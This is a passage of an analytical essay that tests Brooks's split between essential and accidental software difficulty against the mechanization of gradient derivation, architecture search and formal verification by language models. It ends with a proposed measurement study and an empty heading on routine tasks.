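The 2019 studies had traced much of the success of architecture search to search spaces that people had built. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to build the search space. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first designs and tests complete networks for a task. It then divides the best one into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. A conventional evolutionary search looks for the best combination of modules.

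The system beat all the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from heart recordings to chess positions. It also beat the expert's design on all ten tasks for which the benchmark supplied one, although those designs are several years old and each result comes from a single run. On seven of the tasks, the language model was told only the shape of the data and how success would be measured, though it could also inspect the data.

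The language model's first design alone beat the best published result on ten tasks. The later search cut the error on images projected onto a sphere from 45.08% to 38.71%, but brought no improvement on two other tasks. Control experiments indicated that the gains came mainly from the architecture and not from the training recipe, as Yang and colleagues had found for earlier work. Weaker language models sometimes failed to write a usable search space.

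In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), agents following a research direction set by a person raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.91% to 94.11%. This 75-point gain mostly reflects a very weak first network. Random architectures that Yang and colleagues drew from the DARTS space averaged 97.03%, although the two results are not strictly comparable because the agents were looking for lightweight networks.

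Other systems combine design and training. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that examines a network's internal state during training and tries to correct failures in its learning. The agent can change the architecture, the data, the update rule or the training objective.

### Which steps machines now do

Whether architecture design was mechanized depends on the step. The table shows who made the main decisions in three of these projects.

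| Step | Zoph and Le, images | Liu and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | People | People | People |
| Starting family | People | People | Language model, from known types |
| Options to consider | People | Agents | Language model |
| Choice among options | Controller | Agents | Evolutionary search |
| Code for each new design | Program written by people | Agents | Language model |
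| Training recipe | People, then grid search | People | Language model |

In 2016, a machine chose among options and did little else. Ten years later, machines can do every step in the table except decide what counts as success. By Brooks's test of whether a difficulty is inherent, finding a better variant of a known layer is now an accidental difficulty, even though it still takes a human expert a great deal of thought.

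None of these systems has produced a new family of architectures comparable to the transformer. The claim that architecture design was mechanized therefore holds for improving and adapting known designs, but not yet for inventing a fundamentally new one. It is hard to judge how much this exception matters, because people rarely invent new families either and capable coding agents have existed for only a short time. Their failure to produce one so far is weak evidence that they can't.

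The way people set up these searches can also cause them to miss new families, even if the agents are capable of proposing one. Liu and colleagues' speed limit makes the comparison fair, but it would exclude a promising design that runs slowly only because nobody has written fast kernels for it yet. Short tests on small models favour designs that do well immediately.

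## Essential to what, and does judgment vanish or move?

A single job can include deriving gradients, choosing hyperparameters and designing an architecture. Under Brooks's test of inherence, a step is essential if the task would require it whatever tools were used. Applying the test requires defining the task, and most jobs can be accurately described in several ways.

### One job, three descriptions

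Suppose an analyst at a wholesale firm is training a neural network on past sales. The analyst could truthfully describe the job as "computing this model's gradient", "fitting this model" or "predicting next month's demand within 5%".

If the task is to compute the gradient, its values are essential because they are the required result. Deriving the formula by hand is accidental, since automatic differentiation gives the same values.

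If the task is to fit the model, meaning to find parameters that make its error small, the gradient becomes accidental too. For the one-parameter model wx and the single example x = 3, y = 12, the analyst can divide 12 by 3 to get w = 4 without a gradient. A large network can't be fitted by simple division, and gradients are by far the most practical way to train one, but a program could in principle adjust the parameters by trial and error. The learning rate is also accidental, because it is part of one particular fitting method.

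If the task is to predict demand, even the network is accidental. The analyst might do just as well by using last year's figure for the same month or phoning the twenty largest customers. But some work that the narrower descriptions took for granted becomes essential. Someone has to decide whether "demand" means orders or deliveries, and whether to count customers who wanted a product that was out of stock.

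Random variation in demand also limits how often any tool can forecast within 5%. Suppose customers decide independently and buy 100 units of a product in an average month, one each. The monthly total typically varies by about 10 units, the square root of 100. Even a forecaster who knew the exact average would be within 5% in only about four months out of ten. At 10,000 units a month, the typical variation is 1%, and the same forecaster would almost always be within 5%.

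| Step | Compute this model's gradient | Fit this model | Predict demand within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving the gradient's formula by hand | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| Obtaining the gradient's values | Essential | Accidental | Accidental |
| Finding parameters with a small error | Not part of the task | Essential | Accidental |
| Choosing the architecture | Already fixed | Already fixed | Accidental |
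| Deciding what counts as demand | Not part of the task | Already fixed | Essential |

Brooks's bound depends on how the task is described, even when the hours stay the same. Say the project takes 20 days: 4 to derive gradients by hand, 2 to tune hyperparameters, 8 to design the network and 6 to settle with the sales staff what counts as demand. If the firm asked for a neural network that predicts demand, the design work is essential, the accidental share is 30%, and a tool that removes all the accidental work makes the project 1.4 times as fast. If the firm asked only for a forecast, the design work is accidental too, so the accidental share is 70% and the bound is 3.3.

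Even the forecast is a means to an end, presumably stocking the right amount. The firm might not need a forecast if its supplier delivered overnight.

### Quine's mathematical cyclist

The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), raised the same difficulty about essences in general. One might say that mathematicians are necessarily rational but only happen to have two legs, and that the reverse is true of cyclists. For someone who is both, Quine saw "no semblance of sense" in calling some attributes necessary and others contingent, unless one first favours one of the two groupings. He allowed that attributes may be important or unimportant, enduring or fleeting, but he thought the distinction between essence and accident, which he traced to Aristotle, was indefensible.

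The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for someone who shares Quine's doubts, asking whether the cyclist could have failed to be rational is like asking whether the cyclist is "taller than". The question is incomplete until one adds a way of describing the person.

Rini (2010), in *Aristotle's Mathematical Cyclists*, sets out a gap in the argument. Suppose every mathematician is necessarily rational and no cyclist is. Then nobody can be both a mathematician and a cyclist, which is absurd. But there is little reason to accept the first claim. It is more plausible that, necessarily, all mathematicians are rational. This weaker claim allows for a cyclist who is in fact a rational mathematician but could have been neither rational nor a mathematician.

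People can make the same mistake about work. Anyone who writes machine code by hand must keep track of where the machine stores each number. It doesn't follow that a programmer's task of calculating an orbit in 1952 required this, because the calculation could have been given to the machine in another way. Some of the programmers who thought no compiler could replace their inventions may have confused a truth about hand coding with a truth about the calculations.

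Defenders of essences reply that some descriptions are privileged because they express what the thing is. Mars has two moons but might have had only one, so "the number of Martian moons" could have referred to a different number. But the number two must be greater than one, however it is described. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that ordinary things have essential properties too.

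Rini recounts that Aristotle gave the combination "white man" the arbitrary name "cloak" and asked whether being a cloak is an essence. He thought it probably isn't, because a man has an essence but a man plus a colour does not. On this view, a mathematical cyclist has whatever is essential to human beings, and both the mathematics and the cycling are accidental.

This works for people and numbers because there is a good candidate for what the thing fundamentally is. With the analyst's job, it is harder to say which of "fitting a model" and "forecasting demand" corresponds to the man and which to his colour. One way out is to say that the analyst is doing two jobs at once. Some philosophers similarly hold that a wax statue and its lump of wax are two things, since melting would destroy the statue but not the lump. The gradient could then be closer to the essence of one job than of the other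 without contradiction. But two jobs would give two accidental shares for the analyst's hours, and Brooks's bound needs a single one.

### The user's problem as the privileged description

Software writers do have a candidate for the privileged description, which is the problem the user wants solved. Moseley and Marks based their definition of essential complexity on it. They call a difficulty accidental if the team could possibly produce a system that users would accept as correct without dealing with that difficulty. They also offer a quick test: if users don't know what something is, such as a loop counter, it can't be essential. The manager who wants the forecast may never have heard of a gradient, so the gradient is accidental.

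Moseley and Marks then had to limit the choice of tools, because if any imaginable tool is allowed, one can imagine a product that already solves the user's problem completely, which leaves nothing essential. They suggested considering only general-purpose tools, meaning those not built for one subject area. But the tools that count as general-purpose change over time. A language model that can write a forecasting program on request is a general-purpose tool, and it removes work that no programming language of 2006 would have removed. Their line between essential and accidental complexity therefore also depends on the date, though less obviously than Brooks's.

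They also assumed that users understand the problem they want solved, and admitted that this might be optimistic. But Brooks wrote that clients "do not know what they want" and usually don't know which questions they have to answer. He thought it impossible to specify a modern software product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. If he was right, the user's problem becomes clear only as the work proceeds, so nobody can use it at the start to sort the work into essential and accidental parts.

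Some features don't solve a problem. *The complexity of user experience* (Kleppmann, 2012) describes an online shop whose confirmation emails have to cover some 100 million combinations of order details. The shop could send a list of fragments, or it could build a small grammar that turns any combination into readable prose. The goods arrive either way, but customers may come back because of touches like the grammar. Kleppmann regards such features as no less essential than useful ones, while admitting that they can't be matched to an item on a list of requirements.

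#### Requirements as what all solutions share

Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, gives a stricter definition. A requirement for a goal is a feature that every design that achieves the goal must have. If n designs would achieve it, with sets of features F₁ to Fₙ, the requirements are the features in all of the sets:

R = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

Suppose three designs would each predict demand within 5%. The first uses the sales history, a neural network and gradients. The second uses the sales history and a seasonal average. These two share only the sales history, so only that could be a requirement. The third design is to phone the customers, which doesn't need the sales history, so that isn't a requirement either. In Ralph's own example, a company writes detailed requirements for antivirus software until someone asks why it doesn't switch to an operating system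 with fewer viruses.

Under this definition, a newly discovered design can remove features from R but never add one. As long as the goal stays the same, discoveries can therefore only move features from essential to accidental, which fits the history of compilers and gradients. Nobody can be certain that a feature is essential without being certain that no design is missing from the list. Ralph concedes that less certainty is sometimes enough. If a well-informed insider says that the board will reject anything that doesn't run on an iPhone, that may be reason enough to call running on an iPhone a requirement.

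Ralph objects to saving more requirements by making them conditional (if the product is a website, it must follow the standards for websites), because virtually every design decision would then become a requirement, given some other decision. The objection is close to Quine's, since a feature would then be necessary only under a certain description of the product.

The 2018 essay *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* argues that most of the things people call requirements are design decisions. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) takes a milder position, accepting that a list of requirements is never complete but maintaining that people can and must still engineer requirements.

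Calling something a requirement may also affect which designs people come up with. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, asked 42 postgraduate students to sketch a health and fitness app from a list of 25 features. Half read that the system "might" provide each feature, such as measuring calorie intake, and half read that it "shall". Judges scoring the anonymized sketches rated the "shall" group's work less original but more practical. A second experiment, in which 34 students got either the same ideas or a prioritized list of requirements, had similar results. An hour of sketching by students is weak evidence about professionals, but it suggests that people who believe a feature is essential are less likely to find a design that shows it isn't.

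### How payroll requirements gave way to a price

Brooks's essay contains a good example of requirements that turned out to be negotiable. He recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s, study after study showed that firms would not use standard packages for payroll, inventory control or accounts because their needs were too specialized and varied too much from case to case. By the 1980s such packages were in wide use, though Brooks thought they had become only somewhat more flexible and firms' needs were, if anything, more diverse.

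He attributed the change to the price of computers. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million machine felt able to spend another $250,000, an eighth of the machine's price, on a custom payroll program. The same program would have cost five times as much as a $50,000 office computer, so buyers of those computers took the standard package and changed their payroll procedures to suit it.

Payroll procedures are arbitrary institutional rules of the kind Brooks had counted as essential under conformity, but the firms that bought packages changed their procedures instead of the software. Tax law presumably stayed the same, so some of the rules were fixed. The rest were preferences, though they had looked like facts about the task, and firms kept them for as long as they could afford to.

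The example doesn't contradict Brooks, who recommended buying software because it saves conceptual work. But it makes the essential share harder to measure, since the same payroll rule can be essential to a firm with an expensive computer and optional to a firm with a cheap one. It might be more useful to ask what a firm would pay to keep a requirement. Brooks gave no figures for how many firms changed their procedures, so his explanation is an experienced observer's opinion.

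Mark Seemann (2020), in *How does software development relate to reality?*, goes further and calls the distinction a false dichotomy, at least for software. Seemann retells Dan North's story about a project in which printing data was a core requirement. The users put the printout next to their computers and typed the data into another system. When someone asked whether they would rather have the data appear there automatically, they were astonished that this was possible.

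Seemann also doubts that businesses have a fixed set of rules for software to represent. The German government might want to place a firm's largest order ever, on special terms, and a senior manager might agree to a deal. If the French government later asked for something similar, another manager might agree to a different deal. A programmer looking for the firm's rule about such orders would not find one. In an earlier essay, *Yes silver bullet* (2019), which addressed Brooks's argument on its own terms, Seemann had still accepted that software development has an inherent complexity.

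Seemann's suggestion that there may be no essential complexity is stronger than these examples support. The need for a printout disappeared, but the data still had to get into the other system. Somebody also had to discover this by asking the users, which is the kind of work Brooks considered hardest. Jon Suda, whose essay had prompted Seemann's, replied that even people who invent a new business have to know what they want to achieve before they can build the software for it. The printout story does show that people who do a job every day can be wrong about what it requires.

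### Whether judgment moves up a level

A defender of Brooks can accept all of this and still argue that mechanization never removes judgment, because people then exercise it at a higher level. An analyst who no longer derives gradients chooses models, and once a program does that too, the analyst decides what to predict. In terms of the three descriptions, each new tool moves people from the gradient to the fit, and then to the forecast.

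Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who similarly said that "automatic programming" had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Parnas argued that in most cases people still had to specify how to solve the problem, not just what the problem was.

The table applies the defence to the three machine learning cases. Nobody has timed the work, so the last column is an estimate.

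| Step mechanized | Decisions left to people | Do they take less skilled time than the old step? |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving gradients | Which quantity to differentiate, how to keep the calculation stable, how much memory to use | Almost certainly, for most models |
| Choosing hyperparameter values | What to measure, which ranges to search, how much computing to spend | Probably, once a tuner is running |
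| Choosing among architectures and, by 2026, proposing new variants | What counts as success, what limits a design must respect | Doubtful in 2016, when experts built the search space; probably by 2026, for variants of known designs |

Many of the decisions in the middle column predate the tools, so the judgment they require hasn't moved. People who derived gradients by hand also had to decide what to differentiate, and people who tuned by hand also had to decide what to measure. Judgment moves only when a tool creates a decision that nobody had to make before, such as which ranges to give a tuner or whether a suspiciously fast AI-written kernel computes the right answer.

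Suppose a machine takes over J hours of judgment, people still spend K hours on other decisions, and they spend N hours on new decisions that the machine has created. The total goes from J + K to K + N, so judgment moves without shrinking only if N is about as large as J. For example, an analyst who used to spend 40 hours choosing hyperparameters and 5 deciding what to measure might now spend 3 hours choosing the ranges for a tuner and the same 5 on the measure. The total falls from 45 hours to 8, because only 3 hours have moved and 37 have vanished. But everything the analyst still does is judgment, so to the analyst it can easily look as if judgment had only moved.

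Building the tool takes judgment too, but many people can share the result. If experts spend 500 hours on a tuner that 1,000 analysts use, that comes to half an hour of expert time per analyst.

The defence is more convincing as a claim about a whole field. If Berry is right that people use good tools to take on harder problems, the analyst may spend the 37 hours on forecasts that the firm never attempted before. Each forecast then takes less judgment, but the analyst uses as much judgment in a day as before. The remaining decisions may also require a rarer skill, since someone good at calculus may be bad at working out what a firm should predict, and counting hours doesn't measure that difference.

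The defence is informative only if its supporters name the higher level in advance. They might predict, for example, that analysts with a tuner will spend at least as long on ranges and measures as they used to spend on values. A few weeks of time sheets could prove that wrong. The same prediction about gradients would very probably have failed.

If people who say judgment moves to a higher level define that level as whatever machines can't yet do, no outcome can count against them. In 2016 they could have pointed to the design of the search space. By 2026 a language model could build the search space, and they could point to the choice of objective. If a machine learned to choose good objectives too, they could still point to the person who decided to switch it on. Somebody will always have to want the forecast, but wanting it takes hardly any time, and Brooks's bound concerns only time.

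## Can the distinction predict anything, or does it only sort work afterwards?

Brooks thought people could use the distinction to plan. In his 1995 reply to critics, he called it "a sure guide as to what kinds of attacks to make". To use it that way, people have to be able to tell what work a tool can take over before the tool exists. Compilers and gradient software are easy to classify today because everyone knows what work they replaced.

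### What a prediction would need

A prediction would be a dated list of kinds of work, each labelled essential or accidental, so that nobody can change the labels later. The labels must not depend on whether a tool has removed the work, or the list could never be wrong. Someone also has to say in advance what to measure, such as the hours people spend on each kind of work, and when.

When Brooks reissued *The Mythical Man-Month*, he reduced the 1975 text to bare assertions in a chapter called *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, and described most of them as "operationally testable". One is that a finished product that works as part of a larger system takes about nine times as much effort as a program written for private use. In the preface to the new edition, he remarked on how few of the assertions anyone had proved or disproved. He never made a similar list for essential and accidental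 work, and the nearest thing is his verdicts on particular tools in the 1986 essay.

### The tenfold forecast

The essay's best-known forecast was that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years. With one year left, Brooks wrote, "my prediction seems safe". He also said he would change his mind if an independent user reported a tenfold gain from one method, tool or product.

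But the forecast hardly tests the distinction. Even the gain from high-level languages, the biggest so far, had taken many years to spread. Someone who had never heard of essence and accident could have predicted from that record that no single tool would bring a tenfold gain in a decade.

The result also depends on how one counts. Brooks wrote that using n copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by n. If ten firms buy a package that each would otherwise have written, the gain is tenfold, and by 1995 packages were selling in the thousands and millions. The forecast holds only if the mass market doesn't count as a single development, or if productivity means the output of one team.

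Brooks's more hopeful forecast, that many innovations together would bring a tenfold gain by 1996, was less accurate. In 1995 he thought it had been, if anything, too optimistic.

### A scorecard

Most of Brooks's claims about what would stay hard have no deadline, so a result from 1996 doesn't settle them. The table scores each subject at two dates. Where nobody measured the gains, the score is a judgment.

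| Subject | Brooks in 1986 | By about 1996 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Smaller gains than from the first high-level languages | No tenfold gain; object-oriented methods spread slowly | Too pessimistic, according to Luu |
| Environments and tools | Further returns "must be marginal" | Wrong, if Yourdon's fivefold gains are typical | Wrong |
| Faster workstations | Welcome, but thinking already fills most of the day | No tenfold gain from speed alone | Too pessimistic |
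| Artificial intelligence | No tenfold gain | Right | His reasons no longer hold |
| Automatic programming | Works in a few narrow fields; wider use is hard to imagine | Right | Wrong |
| Graphical programming | Nothing convincing will come of it | Right | Mostly right |
| Verification: labour | Does not promise to save any | Right | Probably wrong |
| Verification: scope | Shows only that a program meets its specification | Right | Right |
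| Bought software | The most profound long-run trend | Right, and packages were easier to adapt than he had thought | Right |
| Prototyping | Clients can't specify a product before trying versions of it | Right, though many buyers ignored it | Right so far |
| Incremental growth | Keep a running system and add to it | Right | Right, with tools he did not foresee |

Luu supplies most of the evidence on languages, tools and hardware. Brooks judged that new languages would bring few further gains. Scripting languages appeared soon afterwards, and languages that manage memory automatically later took over most programming. Brooks also asked how much more computing power a programmer could use fruitfully, yet in the mid-1980s slow machines still made a spellchecker a serious engineering project.

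Luu's most detailed example is Windows 2000. Microsoft had no version control system that could handle so much code and also support branches, which let groups work on separate copies and merge them later. Instead, the team copied the whole source tree and merged the copies by hand. The team had 1,400 developers but could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, or one change per developer every 14 days. Luu thinks better tools and faster machines could have made this work about ten times faster.

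This is a poor example of the boundary moving, since merging files by hand is accidental work by any definition. It counts against Brooks's estimate of how much accidental work was left. Much of this work didn't exist in 1986, when no team was building anything so large. More ambitious projects create new accidental difficulty, so the total doesn't simply shrink as tools improve.

Brooks guessed that the biggest remaining gain in programming environments might come from a database that kept track of details for a group of collaborators. Modern version control is something like that, but he wrongly expected the gain to be marginal.

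Incremental growth also shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of difficulty. Brooks counted it as an attack on the essential difficulty, and reported that student teams could produce much more complex programs in four months by growing them than by building them. But a large team can keep its system running only if it can rebuild and test the system often, which depends on tools of the kind Brooks had dismissed. According to Luu, when Brooks heard in 1995 that Microsoft rebuilt its software every night, he thought even daily builds might be too much work.

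#### The forecasts about AI

Brooks's failed predictions about artificial intelligence and automatic programming do count against the distinction, because machines took over work he had called conceptual. He doubted AI mainly because it had no common body of technique. The methods for recognizing speech had little in common with those for recognizing images, so he saw no reason to expect a method that would transfer to programming. Luu pointed out in 2020 that neural networks now recognized both speech and images.

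Brooks knew that automatic programming had worked in some cases, such as generators for sorting programs and systems for solving differential equations. In these cases, a few parameters described the problem, many solution methods were already known, and explicit rules said which to use. He found it hard "even to imagine" how this could extend to ordinary software. Language models don't need such rules. In Jeong and colleagues' architecture study, a model designed and coded networks from little more than the data and a measure of success.

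Coding agents are also in wide use. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions of its Claude Code agent, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported average use of 20 hours a week. Hours of use don't measure time saved, so this figure can't show a tenfold gain.

Brooks predicted the uses of such help more accurately. He expected expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, to bring the best programmers' experience to beginners. He also imagined a debugging assistant that used knowledge of a particular program's structure. He assumed that people would first have to find articulate experts and extract their rules, but language models acquired much of this knowledge from text.

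#### Where the distinction did better

Graphical programming is the best evidence that Brooks's distinction can predict. He based his forecast against it on invisibility, one of his four essential properties of software. Harel predicted in 1992 that successful development would instead "revolve around visual representations". Programmers still write mostly text. The result is less clear-cut than it seems, because Harel expected algorithms to stay textual, and Brooks also argued from the small screens of the time, which have nothing to do with essential complexity.

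The claim about prototyping has held up too, though US defence buyers were slow to accept it. According to the notes to the 1995 edition, a standard revised in 1988 allowed other ways of working, but buyers still specified everything first in most procurements. The experts who used AlphaEvolve still spent months finding out what to ask of it, which supports Brooks's claim.

### Program verification

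Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Brooks called this a powerful idea and expected it to matter for secure operating system kernels. He did not expect it to save labour, because verification took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs.

The seL4 kernel bore out both expectations. Its developers at the research group Trustworthy Systems verified 7,500 lines of C code with a proof of 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of code. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimated that such software cost two to three times as much as ordinary software, and attributed the difference mainly to the labour of writing proofs. For a time, AI helped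 only with parts of that labour. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a specialist reported that Claude Code completed many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager".

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic says verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. At that rate, 123 programs would take 2,460 person-years.

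However, the two efforts proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code behaves as a detailed model of the kernel says it should. Claude's proofs show that certain test programs built from the libraries exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of the machine. They run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

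#### Does verification save labour now?

Brooks's claim was about how the work of proving a program correct compares with the testing and repair it saves. Suppose a project spends 40 days on testing and repair, and a proof would save 30 of them. If people need 60 days to write the proof, verification adds 30 days to the project. If a machine writes the proof and people spend 5 days stating what to prove and checking the setup, verification saves 25 days.

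Claude's proofs undermine Brooks's reason, since writing proofs no longer has to take years of expert work. They don't yet establish a net saving, which would require figures for the hours people spent and the hours of testing and repair they avoided. Some saving still seems likely, because Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

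#### Where the specifications came from

Brooks's other claim, that even perfect verification "can only establish that a program meets its specification", is true by the definition of verification, so no tool could make it false. Tools could still change the difficulty of writing the specification, which he considered the hardest part of the job.

The 123 libraries don't test this, because hardly anyone had to write a new specification. According to OpenNET, software converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs, into formal statements. Almost every program should avoid crashing, so nobody had to decide what each library was for. A payroll program that paid everyone twice without crashing would meet the same specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format, but people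 had written that standard long before.

A May 2026 evaluation comes closer to a test. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, and 81.3% also passed a stricter comparison with a reference specification. So translating a stated problem into formal language is largely mechanized, at least for benchmark problems. Brooks's difficulty comes earlier, when the client doesn't yet know what to ask for. Someone also has to judge the arguably valid specifications that failed the stricter comparison, since a specification that differs from the reference may be wrong or may be a reasonable reading of an unclear problem.

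Brooks's warning that proofs can contain mistakes matters less than it did, because a computer now checks each step. The remaining risk is that people make wrong assumptions about the machine or leave parts of the system out of the proof. The seL4 developers, for example, had not verified 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code.

#### How the 1986 definitions sort this work

Verification also shows that Brooks's definitions could do better than his forecasts. In 1986 he distinguished specifying, designing and testing the conceptual construct from representing it and "testing the fidelity of the representation". Proving that code meets its specification is a way to test that fidelity, so a reader in 1986 could have labelled such proofs accidental and the writing of specifications essential without knowing about later tools.

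Forty years later, these labels look good. Machines write the proofs, and people still decide most of what programs should do. The test of thinking would have given proof the opposite label, because proving seL4 correct took years of highly skilled thought. Brooks's own definition allowed the prediction, but he missed it because he judged verification by how much work it took at the time. But this is one case, and it is much easier to pick out now than it would have been in 1986.

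### Is the argument circular?

Brooks wrote that the great past advances had all removed accidental difficulties. If "accidental" means "removable by a tool", this claim is true by definition and will hold for every future tool. Whenever a tool takes over work that people called essential, they can relabel the work as accidental and keep the claim.

In 1986, Brooks sorted work by a rule that didn't depend on which tools existed. He called registers, channels and disks accidental because the abstract program doesn't contain them, and one can check that without knowing whether compilers exist. The same rule made algorithms essential, so a tool that devised better algorithms could refute him by taking over essential work.

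Such tools now exist, to judge by the AI-written kernels that beat the experts' in Li, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. A defender of Brooks can admit that a tool has taken over essential work, in which case the distinction has content but tools are not limited to accidental work. Or the defender can classify algorithms as accidental, as Brooks's own 1995 remark about "the implementation itself" would permit. There is no sign that Brooks made that remark to escape a counterexample, but anyone who reclassifies algorithms today because machines can now do the work is arguing in a circle.

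#### Parnas on sliding definitions

Brooks wrote that he agreed completely with a very similar complaint by Parnas about the term "artificial intelligence". Parnas had observed that people often define it as using computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. He objected that this definition has "a sliding meaning", because people stop regarding a program as AI once they see how it works.

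Under Parnas's definition of AI, a problem stops counting as AI once people understand the program that solves it. Similarly, if "essential" means work that takes human thought, work stops being essential once nobody has to think about it. Deciding how to use index registers took thought in 1952, but by 1957 the FORTRAN compiler did it.

The test of inherence is steadier, because whether a payroll program must apply the overtime rules doesn't depend on what computers can do. But people usually judge whether something is inherent by imagining the task without it, and they tend to imagine doing the task with tools they know. The users in North's story thought they needed a printout because they had never seen two systems exchange data.

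Parnas described automatic programming as a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people yet had. If this is a definition, automatic programming can never be achieved, because any system that achieved it would become another available language. In the early 1950s people used the term for systems that turned formulas into machine code, and by 1986 Brooks simply called their successors languages.

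Tying the distinction to a date removes most of the difficulty in testing it. "Work that took human thought in 1986" describes a definite set of tasks, and anyone can check what became of them. Undated claims, such as that tools will never reduce the essential work of software, are harder to test because any task that tools take over can be reclassified as accidental.

### Can the share be measured?

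Another reply to the charge of circularity is that the accidental share is a quantity, and Brooks thought measurement could settle it. Glass and colleagues came closest to measuring it, in a study that found four times as much intellectual as clerical work. They wanted to settle a dispute between people who thought anyone could write software and people who thought it was the most complex activity the human mind had ever undertaken.

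The researchers concluded that people who believe "software development can be automated" underestimate how intellectual even simple software tasks are. This assumes that machines can't do intellectual work. Deriving gradients, designing network layers and writing proofs were non-routine for the people who did them, but machines now do all three. The 4-to-1 ratio describes how the work felt or looked in 1992, and showing what tools could remove requires a separate argument.

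Later summaries also stretched the result, which came from timing novices as they worked on requirements. In his column *Sorting out Software Complexity*, Robert Glass wrote that the findings came down "solidly on the intellectual" side, and took them to support those who find software work extremely difficult. *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*, his list of established facts about the field, applies the figure to all software work. Fact 22 begins, "Eighty percent of software work is intellectual."

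Even if the 80% figure held for the whole job, it would barely limit the possible speedup. If all the clerical work and a fraction f of the intellectual work are accidental, the accidental share is 0.2 + 0.8f. Perfect tools would then make the work at most 1.25 times as fast if f is zero, 2.5 times if f is one-half, and ten times if f is seven-eighths. Glass and colleagues measured the 0.2 and the 0.8 but not f, which is what Brooks and Luu disagree about.

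Glass's column gives a reason to think that f could be large. He recalled a finding that a program's requirements multiply by 50 or more during design, as each choice creates new things the program must do. If that is right, most of what designers think about exists only because of earlier choices. By Ralph's definition these added requirements are accidental, since a different design would not have them. Glass drew the opposite conclusion, that such growth makes automation implausible. Neither conclusion can rest on the number, because Glass remembered hearing it from a conference speaker who, when asked, could not give a source.

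### A test that could fail

A fair test would begin with observation. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) studied software developers in their normal surroundings using time-and-motion methods, which record what workers do and for how long. Researchers could do the same with, say, 30 varied projects, dividing each into steps and recording the human hours spent on each.

Raters would then use Brooks's 1986 wording to label each step from a written description, deciding whether it forms or tests the concepts, or represents them and checks the representation. The instructions would not mention tools. A separate panel would label the same steps as routine or non-routine, as in 1992, so that the two tests could be compared with each other and with any other criteria. If two panels with the same instructions agree no more often than chance, the distinction has failed, and there is no need to wait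 for the results.

The researchers would publish the labels in, say, January 2027 and repeat the projects in January 2030 with comparable teams and the best tools then available. The observers timing the work would not see the labels. The teams would have to build the same products as before, because otherwise they might use the saved time to build something more ambitious, as Berry expects. Independent users would have to accept the new versions as equal in quality to the originals. Time spent checking a machine's work would count towards the step being checked, and time spent on any wholly new work would count towards the total.

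If a project needs 60 hours for conceptual steps and 40 for representational ones, Brooks's bound on the speedup is 100/60, or about 1.7. The table gives three possible results.

| | 2027 | 2030, result A | 2030, result B | 2030, result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual steps (hours) | 60 | 54 | 30 | 18 |
| Representational steps (hours) | 40 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Total (hours) | 100 | 64 | 34 | 30 |
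| Speed-up | – | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Result A would fully support Brooks, because tools removed mostly the work labelled accidental and the speed-up stayed under the bound. Result C would refute him, because both kinds of work shrank by 70% and the labels did not predict which would shrink more. In result B, representational work fell by 90% and conceptual work by half. Toolmakers could then still use the labels to predict which work was likely to go first, but not to put an upper limit on the overall speed-up.

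## Which features of a task foretell that it will be mechanized?

A forecaster who stops using the word "accidental" can look instead for features of a task that are observable before any tool for it exists. Brooks's essay lists some, and economists and AI researchers have since proposed others. A good criterion would identify which tasks will be mechanized and, ideally, in what order and when.

### Brooks's favourable properties

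Brooks argued that automatic programming had its early successes with problems such as sorting because they have few parameters, many known methods of solution and explicit rules for choosing among those methods.

Suppose a firm wants a program that sorts its customer records alphabetically. The parameters are the number of records, the size of each and the available memory. The known methods include insertion sort, which puts each record in its place among those already sorted, and merge sort, which sorts small batches and then combines them. A rule might be to use insertion sort for fewer than 50 records, and merge sort when the records don't fit in memory. Given the parameters, a generator can pick a method and write the code.

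Anyone can check for these properties before a generator exists, so the list avoids the circularity of defining "accidental" as "removable by a tool". It was a good guide to what the generators of the 1980s could handle. But Brooks was wrong to also take their absence as a reason to doubt that automatic programming would spread, because the properties were conditions for the success of one technique, and language models didn't require them.

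### Routine and non-routine tasks

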